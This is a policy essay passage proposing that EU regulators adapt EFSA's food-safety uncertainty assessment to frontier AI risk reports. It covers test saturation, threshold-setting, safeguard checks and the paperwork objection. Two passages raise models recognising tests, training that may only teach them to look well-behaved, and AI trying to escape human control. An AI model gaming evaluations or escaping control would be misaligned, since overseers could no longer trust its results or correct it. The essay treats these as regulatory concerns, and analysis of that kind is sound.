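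None of this would stop a developer from lying about its evidence. To prevent that, the EU has to rely on fines, whistleblowers and people with access to the original data.

### Are AI tests stable enough to standardise?

Pesticide assessment is manageable because most applications follow a standard procedure. Experience with old rat studies also helps in interpreting new ones, because rats have hardly changed since toxicologists introduced the safety factor of 100 in the 1950s. Regulators of AI can rely less on past results because AI tests can lose their value within months.

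A test can no longer measure progress once models solve nearly all of it. This has already happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether AI can automate research, according to a commentary on the company's report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Models may also recognise tests, and Cotra points out that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught them to do well on measures of good behaviour. She thinks there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control.

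It is therefore too early for a standard procedure under which a model counts as safe if it passes a fixed set of tests. Nobody could calibrate such a procedure, because the tests and the models would change before enough outcomes were known. In EFSA's terms, each new frontier model needs a case-specific assessment.

The assessment could still use standard wording for the core questions, a standard probability scale and a standard minimum number of test runs, because none of these depends on how capable models are. EconoTimes reports that when Anthropic opened its offices to METR, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said that repeatable tests matter alongside access. Any standard test could expire under a set condition, such as when the best models solve more than 80% of its tasks.

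Checks on safeguards are probably easier to standardise than tests of capability. According to the same commentary, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had failed to notice earlier, in a classifier (a program that screens for dangerous content). A weekly check that sends known dangerous requests to every product might have found such a gap much sooner, and it would not require agreement about how to measure the risk of catastrophe.

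### Who sets the threshold?

EFSA's pesticide experts could reach a conclusion because the member states had already told them which margin was acceptable. AI developers currently set most of their own thresholds. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic has changed how it defines some of its thresholds. There can be good scientific reasons for that, but a company should not be free to move a limit as its models approach it.

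The dispute over acceleration shows how much can depend on the definition. METR thought that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold by July. According to Mowshowitz, Cotra read METR's findings as evidence that Anthropic had crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". There would have been less room for disagreement if a decision-maker had specified in advance what to measure and how much certainty to require.

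In the EU, the natural decision-makers are the Commission and the member states. Deciding how much risk to accept in return for the benefits of AI is a political choice, and neither a developer nor a panel of scientists has the authority to make it for everyone. The AI Office could advise, but it is part of the Commission. To keep assessment separate from the decision, as EFSA does for food, the AI Office's scientific panel should publish its probabilities before the Commission decides.

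For an event, such as a cyberattack above a certain cost, the decision-maker needs to specify only a maximum probability. For a quantity, such as the share of dangerous requests that get past a safeguard, it needs to specify both a limit and a level of certainty. For example, it might require developers to be 95% certain that the share is below 1 in 10,000.

Experts still disagree too much about catastrophic risks for a model's legality to depend on a single figure. A threshold could instead trigger further work. If the upper end of the developer's range were above 1%, the panel might have to make its own estimate, and if the upper end of the panel's range were above 5%, the Commission might have to decide whether to restrict the model. These percentages are illustrative, but such steps would make the estimates useful without treating them as exact.

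### The objection that it is only paperwork

Opponents of a mandate could argue, with some evidence, that it would lengthen reports without making any model safer. Anthropic's August report already runs to 186 pages, the AI Office has few people to read such documents, and EFSA has not shown that its guidance led to better decisions. Engineers who spend weeks debating probabilities also have less time to fix safeguards. Cotra's argument adds to the doubt, because she thinks new evidence about loss of control is most needed, rather than verification of companies' existing claims.

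Uncertainty analysis can direct effort to where evidence is missing. After criticising Anthropic's February report, METR expected the company to publish a revised version. It also recommended a larger survey and other indicators that would give earlier warning of progress. These changes would improve the evidence, and a developer that had to list what it could not quantify would have to identify many such gaps in its evidence itself.

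The work required also looks moderate. METR's half a person-year is small compared with the resources of a company that trains the most capable models, although it would be a greater burden for a small developer. EFSA's practice of scaling the work to the decision would help, since a less capable model might need only one collective judgement and a short list.

If a mandate only required developers to file their probabilities, the estimates would be paperwork, however carefully experts produced them. The objection that estimates are just paperwork is much weaker if a high probability of harm, or a serious gap on the list of unquantified uncertainties, leads to more tests or stronger safeguards before release.
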